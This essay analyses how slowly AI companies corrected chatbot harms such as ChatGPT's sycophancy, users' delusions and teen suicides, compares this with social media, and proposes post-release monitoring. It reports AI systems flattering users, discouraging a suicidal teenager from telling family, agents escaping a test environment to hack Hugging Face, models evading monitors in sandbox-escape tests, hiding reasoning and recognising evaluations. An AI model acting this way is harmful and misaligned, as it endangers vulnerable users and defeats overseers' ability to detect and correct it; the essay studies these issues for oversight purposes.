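OpenAI staff had seen people become attached to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and some users said they needed the app to help them manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested OpenAI's model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to use such apps. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. The response lag for ChatGPT starts later because Replika was a different product, but OpenAI staff already knew this type of harm was possible.

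In autumn 2024 OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may use a chatbot more, but it did identify a group for OpenAI to watch.

The first clear sign of delusions among users came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

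That same month Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. Shortly before his death in April, it gave him practical help with a method. His parents sued in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

The New York Times had reported on delusional users by June. In that report, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, said that a person slowly going insane looks to a company like "an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). By November the newspaper had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. As with the deaths linked to social media, these cases can't show how common such crises are or how many would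 have happened anyway.

### OpenAI's estimates and safeguards

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and challenged delusional beliefs. OpenAI released another update in October. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published on October 27, estimates what percentage of users show signs of distress in a given week. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had that autumn. The last two columns show how often replies met OpenAI's standard in deliberately difficult test conversations.

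| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people belong in more than one row, and many would have been unwell without ChatGPT. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors, as OpenAI warned. If software caught 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would correctly flag 630 people among a million users and wrongly flag about 1,000. The raw count would be more than double the true figure.

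Rare harms are hard to detect in a small A/B test. If a new version raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.084%, an increase of a fifth, OpenAI would need about 620,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is too many for a small trial, but the two groups together would be less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. In spring 2025, OpenAI wasn't measuring these signs at all, which was a larger obstacle than sample size.

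The October scores are probably somewhat too favorable to the new model, because OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and then tested the model against it. Clinicians who compared replies found a smaller but still substantial improvement, with 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that undesirable replies had fallen by 65 to 80% in real use. These figures measure the chatbot's replies and don't show whether fewer users became ill.

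Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford concluded that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. MIT researchers found it much improved in simulated crises but weaker with people who felt addicted to chatbots.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. But the October results are a poor guide to flattery in current models. They cover conversations about distress, so a model could do well on them and still praise a weak business plan. OpenAI also retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, after it had changed the personality of GPT-5's successors in response to complaints that GPT-5 was cold.

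### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The company later said these customers preferred the older model's warmth and needed more time to move their creative work.

Many of the users who wanted GPT-4o presumably had no mental health problem and reasonably preferred a friendlier chatbot. But letting people choose also meant that those most attached to GPT-4o could keep using it, so the safer default did little for them. By October, OpenAI had reduced this risk by sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

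In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in a message that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, four employees told the Times. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company began letting users choose a friendlier personality.

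On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI went ahead, although *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that developers could still use the model in their own products.

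### Character.AI

Emotional attachment was central to Character.AI, an app where people talk and role-play with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after what he experienced as a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the app's characters. His mother sued that October, and more families sued later.

The company introduced a more restrictive model for under-18s in December 2024 and stopped them from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The partial fix came two months after the first lawsuit, and the ban came 13 months after it. Both lags are eight months longer if counted from Setzer's death, but the company may not have known about him until his mother sued. It had little excuse for not knowing about the relationships themselves. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*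 (Dupré, 2026) points out that they were evident to anyone who used the platform.

Character.AI settled the families' cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed sum and filed for bankruptcy in October. Dupré attributes the bankruptcy to legal fees and running costs that far exceeded revenue, so it does not prove that protecting minors ruins a chatbot business.

The bankruptcy created a new risk for the same users, whose chats could be sold. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed a sale of the data, which they said included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. On December 2, 2026, the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data.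 The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse the company of presenting a harmful product as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. Texas sued on October 23, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Oregon announced a $2.035 billion action on November 17 (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*).

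OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young people, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. OpenAI also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

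That average is only weak evidence against the claim about dependence. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The claim about manipulation is harder to judge. OpenAI used approval and return visits in ways that rewarded flattery, but it withdrew the April update within days, which fits a mistake better than a plan. Its decisions after it understood the problem, including the goal for daily users in October 2025, would be better evidence for the states.

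Florida sued 15 months after the emails to Altman. The states took longer with Meta, suing about five years after its 2018 survey on problematic use.

### Why one correction took days and the other took months

| Problem and first signal | Change | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme flattery, from its release on April 24, 2025 | Edited system prompt, April 27 | 3 days |
| | Previous version restored, April 29 | 5 days |
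| Delusion and dependence, from the emails of March 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, August 2025 | 5 months |
| | Further safeguards, October 2025 | 7 months |
| | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, February 2026 | 11 months |

Anyone could expose the April flattery by asking ChatGPT about a silly idea and posting the reply. Delusional conversations were private and could last for weeks, and the person having one might believe they had made a great discovery. A corporate recruiter in Toronto, for example, came to believe he had found a formula that would break the internet.

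The April complaints also began the day an update came out, which left little doubt about the cause, and OpenAI had the previous version ready. The possible causes of delusion and dependence included several updates, the memory feature and the length of conversations. OpenAI had no recent version it knew to be safe, and returning to a much older one would have lost the improvements in mathematics and coding. Some delay was reasonable while it built a better model, but it could have started looking for distress in conversations much sooner.

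Some users liked the behaviour that put others at risk, which is the hardest difference to deal with. OpenAI responded to complaints within days in both April and August 2025, first by withdrawing a sycophantic model and then by bringing one back.

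## What the delays imply for oversight of more capable AI

A delay matters more when the product changes quickly. Facebook's feed in 2021 was still much the same product that staff had complained about in 2018, so their memos still applied. OpenAI, by contrast, retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT six months after making it the default. If an AI company took as long as Facebook or Instagram to correct a harm, the correction would reach a system several generations newer than the one that first caused concern, and probably much more capable. Avoiding this depends largely on post-deployment oversight, which means watching a system for harm after release and having the power to change or withdraw it.

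### The lag counted in doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed by human experts, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a response lag lasts L months and horizons double every d months, they grow during the lag by a factor of

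G = 2^(L/d)

A three-year lag contains ten doublings of 3.6 months each, which gives a factor of 1,024. The table compares this with some shorter lags, and with a slower doubling time chosen for illustration:

| Lag | Case | Growth if d = 3.6 | Growth if d = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | GPT-4o rollback | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 5 months | Emails about delusions until GPT-5 became the default | 2.6 | 1.3 |
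| 21 months | Proposal for private teenage accounts on Instagram until the partial fix | 57 | 3.4 |
| 3 years | Hypothetical | 1,024 | 8 |

The factor of 1,024 is an illustration, not a forecast. The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and 1,024 times that is about 14 years of full-time work. Nobody has a set of 14-year tasks to check such a figure against.

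METR's doubling time describes the past fairly reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the three-year growth factor anywhere from about 550 to 2,200.

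In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with a horizon 1,000 times as long is therefore not necessarily 1,000 times as capable, let alone 1,000 times as dangerous.

The most doubtful assumption is that these tasks measure the abilities that matter elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

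Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that an extrapolation of METR's chart, which gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, implying horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Impossible tasks may lower the internal figures, since no model could succeed 80% of the time if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolation, which matters more here than a low starting point. If horizons on real work double once a year, they will grow eightfold in three years.

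The rate that applies depends on the harm. METR's tasks are a reasonable guide for hacking, where the danger comes from software skill, but a poor one for flattery, because a chatbot can encourage a delusion in a few sentences.

### Incident reports

Regulators learned about most social media harms from leaks, lawsuits and the press. Developers of the most capable AI models now have to report some incidents themselves:

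| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for a first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties apply, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
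| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU deadlines come from the code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". SB 53 was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from these developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state rules may not last, because the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of separate state laws, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

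These reports resemble the warnings of deaths and violence that Facebook received from Myanmar, except that the company has to send them. They could shorten the decision stage, since a company will find it harder to leave a problem alone once it has told a regulator about it. They do little to shorten the earlier stages. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so no deadline applies while a harm goes unnoticed.

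New York's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers four things:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

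A chatbot that slowly made thousands of people more dependent or delusional would fit none of these. Of these, only deception can count before anyone has been hurt. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI, New York's rule would probably not have required a report. This gap is serious because near misses give useful warning before anyone is hurt. The EU code does better here because it includes cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody.

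New York will let members of the public report incidents too, which would have helped the researchers and volunteers whom Facebook ignored over Myanmar. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. But the incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2028. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the fines cover. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer with more efficient methods could build a capable model that the law doesn't cover.

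### Monitoring by the companies

AI companies also monitor their systems in use, often by having one AI model read what another is doing. This resembles the platforms' prevalence metrics and internal experiments, but it can be much faster. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent whose behaviour a monitoring system flagged within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. So at least 89% of the time between the behaviour and the stop came after a person had started looking. Instagram also took longer to decide on private accounts than to notice the problem, but its decision took months instead of hours.

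The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, thinks this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The researchers found that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

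A monitor can often spot a bad plan by reading a model's written reasoning, but models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without showing its working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when a tester asks them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

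In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor detected nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it had been told to escape, so the test shows what it can do under instruction but gives little evidence of how often it would try in ordinary use.

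Still, the trend weakens the fastest available signal. Facebook's logs recorded every post its ranking showed people, so the evidence was available to anyone who looked. An agent that can act without leaving a readable trace might prevent the first signal from ever appearing. Rein recommends that companies treat whatever an agent writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record it as carefully as other critical security systems.

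### Outside evaluators and staff who speak out

Outside evaluators examine AI systems much as auditors used test accounts to examine YouTube and TikTok, but some evaluators also get access inside the company. They can shorten the recognition stage by showing executives evidence, and they can help establish whether a fix worked. No platform allowed a similar investigation as quickly as OpenAI did when it brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report in late August, the month after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

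This access still depends on the company's consent. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam called the redactions irresponsible. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a better reason than protecting a company's reputation. METR was also free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust, much as they did with Facebook's statements about its own research.

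Evaluators also need company staff who can talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. They feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing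 openly.

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak trade secrets. But employees don't know what they are allowed to tell evaluators either, so they may well say less. OpenAI could reduce that problem without reopening the case by publishing rules on what staff can share with evaluators.

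SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. These rules could shorten the time between a first warning and recognition of the harm, the stage at which some Facebook staff warnings stalled. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so it might not cover a product manager such as Frances Haugen. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

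### Where the comparison with social media fails

Several differences favour AI companies. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, while Facebook's pre-launch tests mostly measured engagement. They have also responded quickly to some conspicuous failures, as has AISI, a government body. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. It paused its riskiest tests, and by October 1 it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of the work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

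A company's fast response to visible incidents is weak evidence that it would detect hidden ones. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the labs locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as fast as the models.

Testing before release also has a weakness that platforms never faced, because a model may recognize the test. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

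A company that hosts its model can withdraw it within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This is less of an advantage over social media than it seems, because Facebook could change a ranking weight just as fast and spent most of the delay deciding whether to make the change.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, it can't withdraw the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people keep their copies, can remove the safeguards and can run the model where nobody monitors it. A harm from such a model may therefore never be corrected, however quickly the developer reacts. Oversight of open models has to rely much more on testing before release and on protecting the likely targets.

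Some harms may also happen too suddenly for a faster response to prevent them. Instagram could have protected many teenagers by acting a year earlier. But if an AI agent shut down a power grid, the harm would be done within hours, and even the EU's two-day deadline could only help prevent a repeat.

#### Writers for and against the comparison

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin argued in the New York Times in 2023 that social media was humanity's first contact with AI, and that humanity lost. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier warned more specifically in MIT Technology Review in 2024 that advertising, surveillance and lock-in had shaped social media before governments responded, and that AI could go the same way. Fixes at Facebook and Instagram repeatedly stalled when they reduced use, which supports Sanders and Schneier's point about incentives.

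Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, drew the opposite lesson in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argued that controls on social media began with the worst content and kept expanding, and that controls on AI would do the same. This is a reasonable worry about rules on what a chatbot may say, but a weak objection to a duty to count harms or report a break-in.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor challenge the premise about speed. They argue that AI's effects depend on how fast people and organizations adopt it, and that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, so society will have time to adapt. If they are right, the factor of 1,024 greatly exaggerates the change in risk. Their argument works well for hospitals and power stations but less well for chatbots, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users within three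 years of its launch. It also doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, before any customer had adopted anything.

### Design choices for monitoring after release

Before releasing a model, a company could write down which harms it will measure, how, and when the results are due. In spring 2025 OpenAI was not measuring signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users, so it had no baseline for judging its April update. Committing to a measure in advance also makes it harder for executives to dismiss an unwelcome result by attacking the method, as Mosseri did when he called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". For agents, the measure could be the number of unauthorized actions per thousand runs.

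Each measure needs a threshold that triggers action. Suppose a company checks a fresh random sample of 100,000 users every week for signs of psychosis or mania, and normally finds them in 0.07%, or 70 people. It sets the alarm at 96. If detection is perfect and the cases are independent, the alarm performs as follows:

| True rate | Expected cases per week | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
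| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07% (no change) | 70 | 0.2% | About 10 years |
| 0.084% (up by a fifth) | 84 | 11% | About 9 weeks |
| 0.105% (up by half) | 105 | 82% | Just over a week |

An alarm should lead to a default action, such as restoring the previous version, unless a named executive overrules it in writing. Staff at Facebook and Instagram had to win approval for each fix. Under this rule, an executive who wanted to do nothing would have to justify it. For break-ins by agents, a single incident should trigger the alarm, and the default action should be to stop all similar runs, much as AISI paused its riskiest tests.

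The alarm can't show what caused the rise, which might be an event in the news. To find the cause, the company needs a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version for comparison. With about 34,000 people on each version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%. The holdout should exclude minors, and everyone in it should still get urgent safety fixes. A year-long holdout is awkward for AI because the company may retire both versions before the year is over. Holding back one lasting feature, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, would often be more practical, because the company could keep comparing the groups as the underlying model changes.

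Outsiders also need the results. The company could give an evaluator the raw counts and let it publish the totals, redacting only details such as training methods. The evaluator should measure harm itself, which the Meta settlement's auditor doesn't have to do, and the company's staff should have written permission to answer the evaluator's questions. Reports should come more often than the yearly risk assessments the DSA requires of platforms, because at METR's rate, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year but only about 1.8-fold in a quarter.
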